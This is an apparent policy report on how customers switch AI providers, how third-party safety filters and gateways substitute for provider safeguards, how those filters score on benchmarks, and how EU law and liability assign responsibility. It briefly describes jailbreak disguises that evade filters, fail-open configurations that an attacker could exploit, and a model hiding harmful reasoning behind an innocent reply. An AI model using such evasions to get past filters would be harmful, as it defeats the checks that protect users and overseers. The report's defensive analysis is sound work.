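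On 13 October, Anthropic asked for a rehearing, arguing that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse predicted that it would probably take the case (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026). He pointed to three major cases since 2018 in which the full court had reversed rulings that favoured the executive. Even if Anthropic wins, the Pentagon can keep its new suppliers.

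### Does easy exit loosen everyone's terms?

The dispute seems to support a more general argument about competition between providers:

1. Some customers want uses that a provider's policy forbids.
2. At least one rival allows those uses.
3. The rival's model is good enough, and switching to it is cheap.
4. The provider therefore expects to lose customers if it keeps the ban.
5. The provider cares more about that revenue than about the ban.
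6. So it loosens its terms, and other strict providers then face the same choice.

Suppose a customer pays a provider $10 million a year and wants to use its model in a way the provider's policy forbids. If leaving is difficult and there is a 10% chance that the customer will leave over the ban, the ban's expected cost to the provider is $1 million a year. If a gateway makes leaving easy and the chance rises to 60%, the expected cost rises to $6 million. If the ban also attracts $3 million a year from customers who value caution, a provider that cares only about revenue would keep the ban in the first case and drop it in the second.

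The first four premises fit the Pentagon case fairly well, except that switching was not easy. Anthropic told the court that the government's measures could cost it several billion dollars of revenue in 2026 if they stood in full. But the fifth premise failed, because Anthropic kept the two bans anyway. It had earlier agreed to drop most of its other restrictions, perhaps because of the pressure the argument predicts, or perhaps because it thought a military needs broader permissions than the public does.

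Using several models at once can also reduce a customer's pressure on a provider to drop a ban. If the supplies company sends B only the work that A forbids, A keeps the customer and loses no revenue, because it was never going to be paid for that work. A then has no commercial reason to drop the ban, though the ban does little to prevent the forbidden use. The pressure is strongest when a customer insists on a single set of terms for everything, as the Pentagon did.

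A provider and a customer can also settle a disagreement by negotiating, without the customer leaving. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, found that the commercial version of Claude refused some of its requests. Anthropic worked with the agency and its partners to allow uses suited to the agency's work. The agency had a good reason for the exception, and the rules for other customers did not change.

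### What a strict provider can still achieve

A provider that refuses a use still controls what its own model does. If Anthropic was right that Claude was too unreliable for autonomous weapons, its ban kept Claude from making lethal mistakes. Whether the ban reduced total harm depends on the replacement. The ban limits what the customer can do only if the replacement is worse or slower. Michael's remarks about ChatGPT and Grok suggest that the Pentagon lost little, though his word is the main evidence. The refusal also gave lawmakers some time, which could matter if they used it to write rules.

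Easy switching can also help a strict provider, because customers who want strict terms can join as easily as others can leave. In the week after the ban, Anthropic said that more than a million people a day were signing up for Claude, and it became the top AI app in Apple's store in more than 20 countries. But sign-ups don't necessarily bring revenue, and business customers were more nervous. More than a hundred contacted Anthropic, worried about being associated with it. One partner with a contract worth millions of dollars a year switched to a competitor's model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration.

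If every capable provider refused the same use, a customer would gain nothing by switching among them. OpenAI's later limits on surveillance were a step in this direction, prompted by a backlash among staff and users, not by a competitor. Employees of OpenAI and Google also filed a brief supporting Anthropic in the D.C. Circuit, according to the docket in Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. But a shared refusal is fragile, because the customer could switch to any one capable provider with looser terms. The customer could also switch to a sufficiently capable open-weight model with a permissive licence, and its developer could not tighten the terms for copies already downloaded.

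The Pentagon is also an unusual customer. Most customers who dislike a policy can complain or leave, but they cannot declare the provider a security risk or tell other companies to stop dealing with it. Hegseth's threat to compel supply suggests he thought Claude would be hard to replace, since a customer with an equally good alternative has little need to compel a supplier. The case is therefore better evidence of what a government can do to a supplier than of how ordinary competition affects usage policies.

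The Pentagon now has several suppliers, so the next one to refuse a use will have less leverage than Anthropic had in February. An ordinary deployer like the supplies company, by contrast, would probably accept the standard terms or choose another model without saying why, and its provider would learn about the objection only if many other customers left for the same reason. Researchers could test whether such departures loosen policies by tracking the wording of each provider's policy over several years and checking whether bans disappear after a rival drops them.

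## Can deployers and gateways replace the safeguards they lose?

A deployer that changes provider can still enforce its own rules, using software that works with any model. The supplies company could screen questions before they reach a model, screen the answers and restrict what the assistant may do, which would replace some of the lost protection. The best filters catch more than 90% of openly harmful requests and flag almost no harmless ones. But they do much worse on disguised requests, in some languages and on specialist subjects, possibly including the company's own.

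### The available substitutes

A *guard model* is a language model trained to label text instead of answering it. The deployer puts a customer's question or a model's answer into a fixed template, and the guard model returns a label such as "safe" or "unsafe", often with the type of harm. Meta's Llama Guard, Alibaba's Qwen3Guard and IBM's Granite Guardian are all open-weight, so a deployer can run them on its own machines and keep them when it leaves a provider. *AprielGuard* (2025) presents another, from the software company ServiceNow, which checks each text for both harmful content and attempts to manipulate the model it protects, and can give reasons for its labels.

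Most guard models check for a fixed list of harms, but OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard applies a policy that the deployer writes. The supplies company could write a policy that lists the reagents its dosing rule covers and defines what counts as a dose, then apply it to answers from both A and B.

Some providers and cloud platforms offer moderation services that accept text from any model. OpenAI's *omni-moderation* describes a free one for text and images. The service's only dated version is from September 2024, so it may miss newer kinds of misuse. Microsoft's Azure AI Content Safety rates text for hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm, according to MuleSoft's *Azure Content Safety Policy*, a guide to using the service in a gateway. A question about growing a dangerous microbe doesn't clearly fit any of these categories, so a company relying on the service would also need its own list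 of forbidden terms or another filter.

A gateway can run either kind of filter on everything that passes through it. Cloudflare's gateway uses Llama Guard 3 8B, according to Cloudflare's *Usage considerations*. MLflow, an open-source platform for building AI applications, lets deployers write instructions for each filter, for example to permit technical terms that a general classifier would flag. However, traffic sent directly to a provider bypasses the filter, according to *LiteLLM*, a guide by the security company NeuralTrust to adding its filter to the LiteLLM gateway. If an engineer connected the assistant directly to B during an emergency, the filter would not screen the assistant's traffic.

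Deployers can also limit which tools an assistant may use. The application's code enforces these limits, so they don't depend on a model or filter judging text correctly. *ChannelGuard* (2026) tested such limits with closed and open-weight models, and they blocked every attack that tried to misuse a tool. In the paper's example, a team moves from GPT-5 behind Microsoft's filter to a model without a provider's filter. Attacks through tools would still almost never succeed, but malicious instructions typed directly into the prompt would work about four times in five, up from one in three. The paper attributes the increase to the missing filter, not to whether the model is open or closed. ChannelGuard's own text checks made direct attacks much less successful, although reworded attacks still got through.

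Tool limits are therefore the most dependable of these substitutes, but they only prevent harmful actions and don't stop a model from giving someone dangerous instructions.

### One request through the company's filters

Suppose the supplies company has separate filters for questions and answers, and its ordering software sells hazardous reagents only to approved laboratories. During another outage at A, the self-described safety officer again asks what dose of a toxic reagent is harmful, and this time also tells the assistant to order a bottle.

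1. The gateway sends the question to the first filter. If the filter flagged it, the customer would get an error and no model would receive the question. But it resembles an ordinary safety enquiry, so the filter passes it.
2. The gateway finds that A is unavailable and sends the conversation to B.
3. B's model writes an answer that includes the dose, and asks to use the ordering tool.
4. The ordering software finds that the customer's account has no approval for hazardous reagents, and rejects the order.
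5. The second filter checks the answer against the dosing rule and blocks it. The customer gets the product's safety data sheet instead.

B's model broke the company's rule, but the customer got neither the dose nor the reagent.

The last step may not work if the assistant *streams* its answers, displaying the text as the model writes it. MuleSoft's filter passes streamed answers through unchecked. One of Cloudflare's interfaces checks them and logs the result but doesn't block anything. The company running the assistant might have to turn streaming off and make customers wait for the complete answer.

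The checks also work better when they share information. *SAFESHIELD* (Zhou, Sentis and Choudhary, 2026) describes a system that decides whether to admit a request, how to handle it, whether there is enough evidence to answer and whether to release the answer. Without the evidence gathered earlier, the final check's accuracy fell from 96.0% to 69.5%. In the example, the second filter would need the catalogue's information that the reagent is toxic. The deployer controls the settings that contain the *SAFESHIELD* system's rules, and so can replace the model without rewriting them.

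### When the filter itself fails

A filter can break down, so the deployer must choose whether it should *fail closed*, blocking every request it can't check, or *fail open*, letting those requests through.

Many gateways fail closed by default, meaning they block a request when the safety filter doesn't respond. MuleSoft's gateway returns an error if Microsoft's service doesn't respond within five seconds. Cloudflare's blocks the request if its filter doesn't respond, provided the deployer has set at least one category of harm to "block". LiteLLM's *Vigil Guard* describes a filter that also fails closed unless the deployer changes a setting.

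One product can have different defaults for different faults. A filter from Fiddler, which sells AI monitoring software, blocks requests by default if the gateway can't reach it, but lets them through if one of its internal checks fails. Fiddler also warns that LiteLLM versions before 1.91.0 accept some failure settings without an error and then ignore them, so a deployer could choose to block requests when the filter fails and still have them go through.

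A fail-open setting can also cover more than outages. NeuralTrust's applies to every unsuccessful response, including errors for a rejected access key or an exceeded rate limit. If the key expired, the product would keep working with no screening. An attacker might turn off the screening by sending enough requests to exceed the rate limit.

*When Code Becomes an LLM Call* (2026) found a similar fault in Gemini CLI, Google's coding tool. An optional safety check uses a model to judge whether an action complies with a security policy. The surrounding code treats an empty reply, an unreadable reply and a failed request as permission, so five of the check's six possible outcomes allow the action. Two later checks would block the action if they received an error, but the first check has already turned any error into an approval, so they never receive one.

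Failing closed can stop a whole product. *Governed MCP* (2026) describes a system in which a single model must approve every tool call. If that model is down, no agent can use any tool until it recovers. Even when the model is working, it takes about 0.36 seconds per call and handles one call at a time, which limits the whole system to about 2.8 tool calls a second. Failing closed also gives no protection when a working filter returns the wrong verdict.

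The company should also avoid a filter that depends on provider A, because the filter may be down whenever A is down and the company has switched to B. B would then either answer without screening or not answer at all. A guard model on the company's own machines would avoid this. As a compromise, the company could fail closed for questions that mention a listed reagent and fail open for questions about delivery times, using a word list that needs no outside service to tell them apart.

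### Results from independent tests

*BELLS-O* (Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia, 2026) is the broadest recent comparison of filters. It tested 33 filters from 17 developers, including general models that were asked whether a text was harmful. None of the researchers sells filters. The table shows results for some of the filters on 1,100 harmful and 300 harmless English requests.

| Filter | Type | Harmful requests caught | Harmless requests flagged |
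|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard 8B, strict setting | Open guard model | 94.9% | 0.0% |
| gpt-oss-120b | General open-weight model | 93.5% | 0.3% |
| Lakera Guard | Commercial service | 89.6% | 20.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | General closed model | 89.5% | 0.3% |
| omni-moderation | Free service from OpenAI | 74.1% | 2.3% |
| Llama Guard 4 12B | Open guard model | 70.4% | 2.0% |
| ShieldGemma 2B | Open guard model | 18.3% | 0.0% |

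A free guard model can therefore match or beat much larger general models on this task. Qwen3Guard took about 0.2 seconds per request on the researchers' rented hardware, compared with about a second for GPT-5.2. It has a third label, "controversial", for borderline text, so its result depends on how that label is counted. With the label counted as harmless, Qwen3Guard caught 82.3% of the harmful requests.

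The supplies company should expect more false alarms than these results suggest, because Waibl and colleagues left out borderline requests, which make up much of the company's traffic. They also tested only 300 harmless requests, so their result of 0.0% is consistent with a true rate of up to 1.3%.

Disguised requests were harder for every kind of filter. Waibl and colleagues rewrote requests using jailbreaks such as role-play, coded text or an invented emergency. Lakera Guard caught 95.3% of the harmful requests but flagged 81.9% of harmless requests in the same disguises. GPT-5.2 caught 90.5% of the harmful requests and flagged 15.9% of the harmless ones. When they drew the request in large letters made of keyboard symbols, 17 of the 19 filters caught fewer than half of the harmful requests.

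*Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) shows why a single accuracy score is a poor guide. It tested general models and guard models on the same items from seven safety tests. Of the general models, Llama 3.1 8B wrongly flagged 85% of the harmless items, while OLMo 2 7B missed 54% of the harmful ones. The guard models raised fewer false alarms, but several missed more harmful items on subjects outside their documented coverage.

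That coverage may not extend to professional subjects. *ExpGuard* (2026) tested guard models on requests about finance, medicine and law, with each model adjusted to flag 1% of harmless requests. Llama Guard 3 8B, the model in Cloudflare's gateway, caught 35.5% of all harmful requests and 21.4% of the harmful medical requests.

Many filters also miss harmful requests when they are worded formally. *BabelSafe* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) took rules from AI regulations and policy documents in 13 countries and regions and tested filters on requests that broke them. Qwen3Guard 8B caught 44% of the plain versions but only 4% of versions that resembled professional or official enquiries. OpenAI's omni-moderation caught almost none of either. gpt-oss-safeguard, which received the relevant rule with each request, caught 94% of the plain versions and 72% of the formal ones.

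The comparison favours gpt-oss-safeguard because the other filters had to judge by their own categories, which may not cover these rules. But those categories may also miss a deployer's unusual rules, so writing a policy for a guard model that can follow one is likely to help. Zhao and colleagues also trained a guard model on data from the same benchmark, and as expected, it did better still.

### Filters outside English

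Filters tend to do worse in languages with less training data. *SEA-SafeguardBench* (Tasawong, Ngui and colleagues, 2025) tested filters in English and seven Southeast Asian languages, using a score from 0 to 100 that rises as a filter catches more harmful text with fewer false alarms. On general prompts, the average score was 5.7 points lower in the Southeast Asian languages, with the lowest scores in Tamil and Burmese. OpenAI's moderation service fell from 88.0 to 78.3, and Google's Model Armor from 79.1 to 72.5.

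Translating prompts into English would not solve the whole problem, because scores fell by about 36 points even in English when Tasawong and colleagues used prompts that depended on local customs and taboos. They also found that two guard models worked best when the threshold for flagging content was about a 10% estimated chance of being harmful, rather than the usual 50%. A deployer that keeps the default could blame the filter for poor results caused by the threshold.

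*UbuntuGuard* (2026), which covers African languages, found that every family of guard models scored highest in English. Cloudflare's filter supports eight languages, including Hindi and Thai but not Chinese or Arabic. If a deployer serves customers in an unsupported language, its filter may run on every request and still miss much of the harmful content.

A model's own refusals follow a less regular pattern across languages. *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (2026) tested 61 model configurations in ten languages, and 22 of the configurations were easier to misuse in English than in languages with little training data. The supplies company would have to test both its models and its filters in every language its customers use.

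### A million requests

When harmful requests are rare, even a good filter can be wrong about most of the requests it flags, just as most of A's refusals were mistaken. Suppose a large deployer receives a million requests, 100 of them harmful, and its filter catches 90% of the harmful requests and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones. The filter would flag 90 harmful requests and 9,999 harmless ones.

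- It stops 90 harmful requests and misses 10.
- It also stops 1% of the 999,900 harmless requests, which is 9,999.

Fewer than one in a hundred of the 10,089 requests the filter stops are harmful. If a person spent a minute checking each stopped request, the work would take about 168 hours. At the supplies company, where 10 of 10,000 questions a month are harmful, the same filter would stop 9 harmful questions and about 100 harmless ones.

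Using two filters can reduce one kind of error at the expense of the other. LiteLLM can run filters side by side, so that either can block a request, or in sequence. LiteLLM's *Policy Flow Builder* gives an example of a sequence in which requests flagged by a fast filter go to a stricter one, which can still let them through, so a request is stopped only if both filters flag it. The table assumes that each filter has the same error rates as before and that the two filters' errors are independent.

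| Arrangement | Harmful requests stopped, of 100 | Harmless requests stopped, of 999,900 |
|---|---|---|
| One filter | 90 | 9,999 |
| Two filters, either can block | 99 | About 19,900 |
| Two filters, both must agree | 81 | About 100 |

Real filters tend to make some of the same mistakes, so adding a second one would change the results less than this. LiteLLM also suggests listing the same filter twice to recover from temporary faults. But this also means every flagged request is checked again, and some harmful ones may get through if the filter doesn't always give the same result.

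A filter could make the company's fallback arrangement safer than A alone. In the earlier example, sending all of A's refusals to B raised harmful answers from 0.5 to 2.4 a month and reduced wrongful refusals from 999 to about 50. If the company also screened every question with a filter that caught 90% of the requests that led to those harmful answers, harmful answers would fall to about 0.24 a month. Wrongful refusals would rise to about 150, still far fewer than with A alone.

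To match A's safety, however, the filter would have to catch about 79% of the harmful requests that the two models would otherwise answer. Those are probably the best-disguised requests, which filters also tend to miss. At Llama Guard 3's 21.4% detection rate for medical requests, the company would still give about 1.9 harmful answers a month. Whether a filter can replace A's safeguards therefore depends on how well it detects hazardous biology requests, which a general test doesn't measure closely enough.

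The company also doesn't have to block every question it flags. It could give the customer a safety data sheet, ask them to log in with an approved account or pass the question to an employee. A customer flagged by mistake would then wait longer but could still get an answer.

### What a provider can see and a deployer cannot

Some provider safeguards aren't sold separately. Waibl and colleagues left Anthropic's classifiers out of their comparison because other companies can't install them in their own products. A deployer that leaves Anthropic loses those classifiers, though it can build its own filter for the same purpose.

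A provider also has information that a deployer lacks. If someone sends five suspicious questions to each of 20 companies that use provider A's model, A may receive all 100, while each company sees only five.

Providers can also monitor a model's internal activity and full reasoning as it works, which customers who rent the model often can't see. An outside filter checks only the question and the answer, so it could miss a model that reasons about a harmful aim and then writes an innocent-looking reply. A deployer that runs an open-weight model can examine its internal activity and reasoning directly, but needs the expertise to interpret them.

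Confidential warnings are harder to replace. Governments and researchers may tell a provider about a new attack before it becomes public. Anthropic, for example, could train its new classifier for Fable 5 because it knew the technique Amazon's researchers had used. A deployer that hadn't heard of the technique would have had no examples to train or test its own filter on.

The supplies company knows which reagents it sells, which customers are approved laboratories and what each has ordered, so it can tell a routine question about a toxin from an unusual one better than a provider that sees only text. It also decides when its filter changes, so if it keeps the same guard model and policy while switching from provider A to provider B, its staff can compare the two providers' logs using the same categories.

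These advantages work best alongside a provider's safeguards. The company can add rules about its own products to A's screening, but if it leaves A, those rules do little to detect misuse spread across many companies.

### Testing a replacement model

*When Your LLM Reaches End-of-Life* describes how the software company Verint planned to replace Claude 3 Haiku, which was approaching retirement, in a customer-service product that handles 5.3 million chats a month in six regions. The product uses a set of documents to answer questions and is supposed to report when it can't find the answer. The table shows Verint's six steps and the safety checks that a company like the laboratory supplier should add.

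| Step | What Verint did | Safety check to add |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Choose candidates | Kept 11 models that passed its vetting for bias, privacy, licensing, cost and regional availability | Compare classifiers, monitoring and data retention |
| 2. Check the format | Dropped two models that could not reliably produce the format the product needed | Check that the gateway recognises each model's refusals and blocks |
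| 3. Compare answers | Compared correctness and the rate of "I don't know" with the old model's | Compare harmful answers and wrongful refusals, with the company's filters on and off |
| 4. Drop weak candidates | Dropped models that were slower or not clearly more accurate | Set a limit on harmful answers in advance and drop models that exceed it |
| 5. Check style and prompts | Searched for unwanted phrases and tried revised prompts | Repeat the safety tests after every change to the prompt |
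| 6. Cover every region | Chose Qwen3-32B, with Amazon's Nova 2 Lite for work with files | Test every chosen model in every language it will serve |

The study didn't test harmful requests. It used the rate of wrong answers as a stand-in for potential harm, and counted as refusals only cases where the model couldn't find an answer. On Verint's own questions, the refusal rate fell from 11.7% with Claude 3 Haiku to 3.2% with Qwen3-32B. This improved the product, but the study can't show whether the new model also refuses fewer harmful requests. The study also tested only in English, although the product supports several languages.

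Verint's most useful idea for safety testing is to measure the errors of its automatic judge, a model that marked answers as right or wrong. Three people first marked a sample by hand. On Verint's own questions, the judge accepted 90.5% of the right answers but also 37.5% of the wrong ones. If *t* is the first share and *f* the second, the chance that an accepted answer is really right is:

p = t ÷ (t + f) = 0.905 ÷ (0.905 + 0.375) ≈ 0.71

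Verint used such probabilities to estimate how much better each candidate was. Because its hand-marked sample was small, it repeated the calculation with many plausible values of *t* and *f*. On Verint's own questions, Qwen3-32B's rate of correct answers was between 4 and 16 percentage points higher than Claude 3 Haiku's, with 90% confidence.

The formula assumes that right and wrong answers are equally common. In a safety test where only 5% of answers are harmful, most of the answers a judge flags could be harmless, as in the million-request example. The supplies company would need to use a realistic rate of harmful answers and have biologists label a sample by hand.

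Choosing between filters takes fewer examples than measuring their false-alarm rates. Hu found that the ranking of the models tested was stable with about 100 items from each safety test, half of them harmful. But 50 harmless items are too few to reliably reveal a 1% false-alarm rate. The company could measure that rate on ordinary traffic by having the filter flag questions without blocking them, as Cloudflare's *Keep AI interactions secure and risk-free with Guardrails in AI Gateway* describes. After a month, it would have about 10,000 results.

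The test inputs should match what the filter will receive in use. *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (2025) tested five guard models and found that adding even one harmless, irrelevant document to the input could reverse their verdicts. The supplies company's assistant attaches catalogue pages to many questions, so a filter that works on the question alone might fail on the complete request.

Finally, the company should break the filter on purpose before customers depend on it. Engineers can stop the service, use an expired key, exceed the rate limit, delay a reply beyond the time limit and return unreadable text. Each time, they should check whether a harmful test question gets through, on both A and B and with streaming on and off. They can keep every question that exposed a fault and repeat the whole set whenever they change the model, prompt, filter or gateway version.

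## Who should answer for safety when the model can be swapped?

EU law does not specifically require the supplies company to test provider B's model before adding it to the fallback list. The EU AI Act regulates companies that develop powerful models and companies that build products for sensitive uses such as hiring, but the supplies company does neither.

If the assistant caused harm after a switch, the company would be the natural one to answer for it, because it decided what would happen after a refusal. But the company may know little about B's safeguards and be unable to pay for a serious accident, so there is a good case for giving providers and gateways duties too.

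### Duties under the EU AI Act

Under the Act, a "provider" is any company that develops an AI model or system and puts it on the market under its own name, while a "deployer" is an organisation that uses a system in its work. The supplies company has built a system and offers it to the public, so the Act would treat it as a *system provider*. A and B are *model providers*. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) calls these definitions unhelpful and reserves "deployer" for companies that adapt someone else's model for a specific use.

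Under Article 53, model providers must document their models and tell the companies that build on them what the models can and can't do. Article 55 adds duties for providers of models with *systemic risk*, which the Act presumes for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations. They must test these models, including by attacking them, assess and reduce large-scale risks, report serious incidents, and keep the models secure.

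A voluntary code of practice explains how to comply. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) describes four responsibilities that each model provider must assign to people inside the company: risk oversight, risk ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. These assignments clarify who is responsible within A or B, but not how A, B and the gateway should share responsibility.

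Article 55 also applies to each model separately. If A's model has systemic risk and B's does not, a fallback from A to B moves the customer's question from a company that must reduce such risks to one with no such duty. The training threshold may miss some capable models. *Beyond Training* points out that a model trained with less computing power can compensate by reasoning longer or trying many answers, and the Act's threshold doesn't count the computing power this uses.

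The strictest product rules cover *high-risk* systems, which include safety components of regulated products and systems used in eight sensitive areas, such as employment, education and law enforcement. A shop's AI assistant that answers biology questions probably doesn't count as high-risk, although one bad answer from it could do more damage than an unfair decision about a job applicant.

| Duty | Who has it | Status in early December 2026 |
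|---|---|---|
| Document the model and inform companies that build on it (Article 53) | Model providers | Applies, and enforceable since 2 August 2026 |
| Assess and reduce systemic risk (Article 55) | Providers of models with systemic risk | Applies, and enforceable since 2 August 2026 |
| Mark generated content so that software can recognise it (Article 50(2)) | System providers | Applies to new systems since 2 August and to older ones since 2 December |
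| Manage risks, keep records and allow human oversight | Mainly providers of high-risk systems, with some duties for deployers | Delayed to 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |
| Give providers of high-risk systems information and help (Article 25) | Their suppliers | Takes effect with the high-risk rules |

The delay for stand-alone systems, such as recruitment tools, lasts until December 2027, according to CADE's *Council of the EU adopts AI simplification regulation under Omnibus VII*. The end date depends on the type of system, and *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) gives the later of the two dates as August 2028.

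A switch could already breach the marking duty. Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026) explains that the duty covers text as well as images, audio and video. If the supplies company relied on A's service to mark the assistant's answers and B's service added no mark, the company could unknowingly break the rule during an outage.

The Commission's AI Office can now demand information from model providers and fine them. It sent its first requests about three weeks after it gained these powers, according to Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, in Jahangir's *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (2026). OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta reportedly received the requests.

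### When a new model counts as a substantial modification

If the supplies company built a tool to shortlist job applicants, changing the model behind it could have legal consequences from December 2027. The Act treats a high-risk system as new after a *substantial modification*. The system provider must then carry out a new *conformity assessment*, the formal check that a system meets the Act's requirements. Whether a change of model has this effect depends on three questions, which Schnurr (2026), in *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act*, examines in detail:

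1. Is the system high-risk? If not, the rule doesn't apply.
2. Did the original assessment foresee the change? If so, the change isn't a substantial modification.
3. Does the change affect whether the system meets the requirements, or alter its purpose? If it does either, it is a substantial modification.

In one of Schnurr's examples, a vendor moves its recruitment tool to a newer version of the same model, which significantly changes the tool's accuracy. He leaves the answer open because it depends on what the original assessment covered.

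Replacing provider A's model with provider B's is more likely to count as a change that affects compliance than upgrading to a newer model from A. Schnurr sorts the changes that could affect compliance into four layers: the model, the rest of the system, its safeguards and the arrangements for oversight. An upgrade might change only the model, while moving to B also replaces A's classifiers and makes another company responsible for monitoring.

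A vendor could avoid a new assessment by assessing its tool with both models beforehand and describing when it would switch, because the change would then be foreseen. The rule therefore gives vendors a reason to test a backup model before they need it, which the payback calculation did not.

A router's pool is harder to assess in advance, because it keeps gaining models that did not exist when the assessment was done. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that the Act assumes a system has clear boundaries and a fairly stable level of risk once it is in use. Their argument is about AI agents, but it also applies to a product that changes models every day. Schnurr suggests checking periodically whether many small updates have together become a substantial modification. That would suit routers, though he warns of the extra cost.

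The company that makes the change may also take on new duties. Suppose an employer buys a recruitment tool and replaces its model. If this is a substantial modification, Article 25 makes the employer the provider of the modified system, with all of a provider's duties. *Commission´s Draft Guidelines on the Classification of High-Risk AI Systems*, from datalawgy, says a company can also become the provider by putting its own name on a high-risk system, or by giving another system a high-risk purpose.

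The original vendor must then help the employer comply, unless it clearly specified that customers must not turn its system into a high-risk one. But Schnurr finds no direct duty on the employer to tell the vendor about the change. In June 2026 the AI Office was still preparing guidance on these rules.

### Where a gateway fits

A company that builds a high-risk system on someone else's model has to show that the whole system complies. In *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*, Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026) worked with a bank's software and compliance teams to turn the Act's requirements into questions for a recruitment system. They found that some answers depended on technical information only the model provider had. A tool with three models on its fallback list would need that information for all three.

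To close this gap, Article 25 requires suppliers of tools, services and components for high-risk systems to agree in writing what information and help they will give. Schnurr's companion paper, *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (2026), points out that a company using a cloud platform may have a contract with the host but none with the model provider. The host would then have to pass on information it may not have.

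The Act does not define a role for gateways. CERRE (2025), a research centre in Brussels, describes platforms that host many models as "influential intermediaries that the Act barely contemplates". The vendor of a rented gateway inside a high-risk system would probably count as a supplier under Article 25 and need a written agreement. But the Act exempts tools released under a free and open-source licence, other than general-purpose models. A company that ran an open-source gateway on its own machines would therefore have no gateway supplier to ask for help.

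Responsibility is harder to assign when a service chooses the model for the customer. Schnurr treats Microsoft's Copilot as a general-purpose AI system built on OpenAI's models, with Microsoft as its provider. A router that customers use as if it were one model is somewhat similar, so its operator might also count as a system provider. One could argue instead that the router only passes messages along. Neither view is settled law.

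The supplies company's assistant probably isn't high-risk, in which case these Article 25 duties don't apply. The gateway can then move a dangerous question from A to B without owing the company any information under that article.

### Liability after someone is hurt

Liability law determines who pays for harm that safety rules did not prevent. EU countries have until 9 December 2026 to put the revised Product Liability Directive into national law. The directive makes a company that sells an AI agent under its own brand liable for injuries even if the company was not careless, according to ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026). It does not cover purely financial losses, so it would not change, for example, JPMorgan's practice of leaving customers to bear losses caused by its AI agent.

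An injured person still has to show that the product was defective and that the defect caused the injury. If the supplies company's assistant gave a customer a dangerous cleaning instruction, the customer might have a claim against the company even though B's model generated the answer. A claim would be less certain if a criminal used the assistant to hurt someone else, because a court would have to decide whether the assistant was defective for failing to stop the criminal. The directive requires courts to consider reasonably foreseeable use, and attempts to misuse a biology assistant are foreseeable.

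The directive can also make several companies liable for the same injury. Each is then liable for the full amount, and they settle their shares among themselves. This helps victims when a small deployer cannot pay, as long as a court also holds B or the gateway liable.

The Commission proposed an AI liability directive in 2022 but withdrew it in 2025. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the European Parliament split over reviving it in October 2026. Socialist and Green members want AI companies to answer for harm from their models as other manufacturers do. Arba Kokalari, a centre-right member who led work on this year's changes to the Act, says that the EU already has a full set of rules and that parts of the Act are not yet in force. She is right that the high-risk rules haven't had a chance to work, but they would do little for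 a product outside the high-risk category.

Courts in North America have begun to deal with related questions. Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026), in *Law at the Speed of AI*, cite three cases, none of which involved a change of model:

- In *Moffatt v Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal rejected the airline's argument that its chatbot was responsible for its own statements. By the same reasoning, the supplies company could not blame its assistant.
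- In *Mobley v Workday* (2024), a federal court in California allowed a claim that a company selling AI software to screen job applicants had acted as the employers' agent. A supplier that takes over part of a customer's decision may therefore have to answer for it.
- In *People of the State of California v OpenAI Foundation*, filed on 16 November 2026, the state alleges that OpenAI endangered the public by developing and testing powerful models without adequate safeguards, and misled people about its safety. The case may help define how much protection a provider owes the public.

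### Four tests for allocating responsibility

Existing law leaves room to argue about who should be responsible. Reed and colleagues propose dividing responsibility according to each company's knowledge, control, contribution to the risk and ability to prevent harm. Teichmann, in *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act*, uses the criteria of control, foreseeability, benefit and capability. These criteria suggest that responsibility for a swappable model should depend on who controls the risk, who knows about it and who can reduce it most cheaply. It also matters who can pay for the harm.

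| | What it controls | What it knows | What it can do cheaply | Can it pay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Provider | Its model and classifiers | How its model behaves, and misuse across many customers | Train and screen once for everyone | Usually |
| Host | Its filters and customers' access | Traffic on its platform, if it keeps any | Offer shared filters and cut off misusers | Usually |
| Gateway | Default settings, records and sometimes the choice of model | That one model refused and another answered | Change a default for all customers | Varies |
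| Deployer | The permitted models, the prompt, the tools and who gets access | The product's purpose and its users | Limit fallback and add product rules | Often not, for serious harm |

Legal scholars quoted by Reed and colleagues argue that the law should hold a company responsible for a risk only if the company both knew about it and could control it. Swapping models tends to split that knowledge and control between companies. B knows how its own model behaves but doesn't know that A refused the question. The gateway receives A's refusal but may not keep the reason for it. The supplies company controls the fallback list but may have seen no evidence of how either model handles dangerous biology.

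Ability to pay matters because a company can't lose more than it has. Suppose sending A's refusals to B produces 23 extra harmful answers a year, as estimated earlier, and one in 10,000 of these leads to an outbreak that costs $500 million:

expected harm = 23 × (1 ÷ 10,000) × $500 million = $1.15 million a year

If $40,000 of safety tests persuaded the company to let A's refusals stand, the tests would be well worth their cost to society. But if the company is worth only $5 million, the most it can expect to lose is:

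expected loss to the company = 23 × (1 ÷ 10,000) × $5 million = $11,500 a year

So even if the law made the company liable for all the harm, the tests would not be worthwhile for it. Compulsory insurance might help if insurers charged more for untested fallbacks. Blycha and colleagues warn that strict liability could discourage companies that have no practical way to manage or insure the risk from using AI agents at all.

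### Providers and hosts

The best argument for holding providers responsible is that they can protect many deployers at once. If 10,000 deployers each spent $40,000 testing B's model on hazardous biology, they would spend $400 million. B could run a far more thorough test for $10 million, or $1,000 per deployer. If the results are bad, B can also retrain the model or add a classifier, whereas a deployer can only work around the problem.

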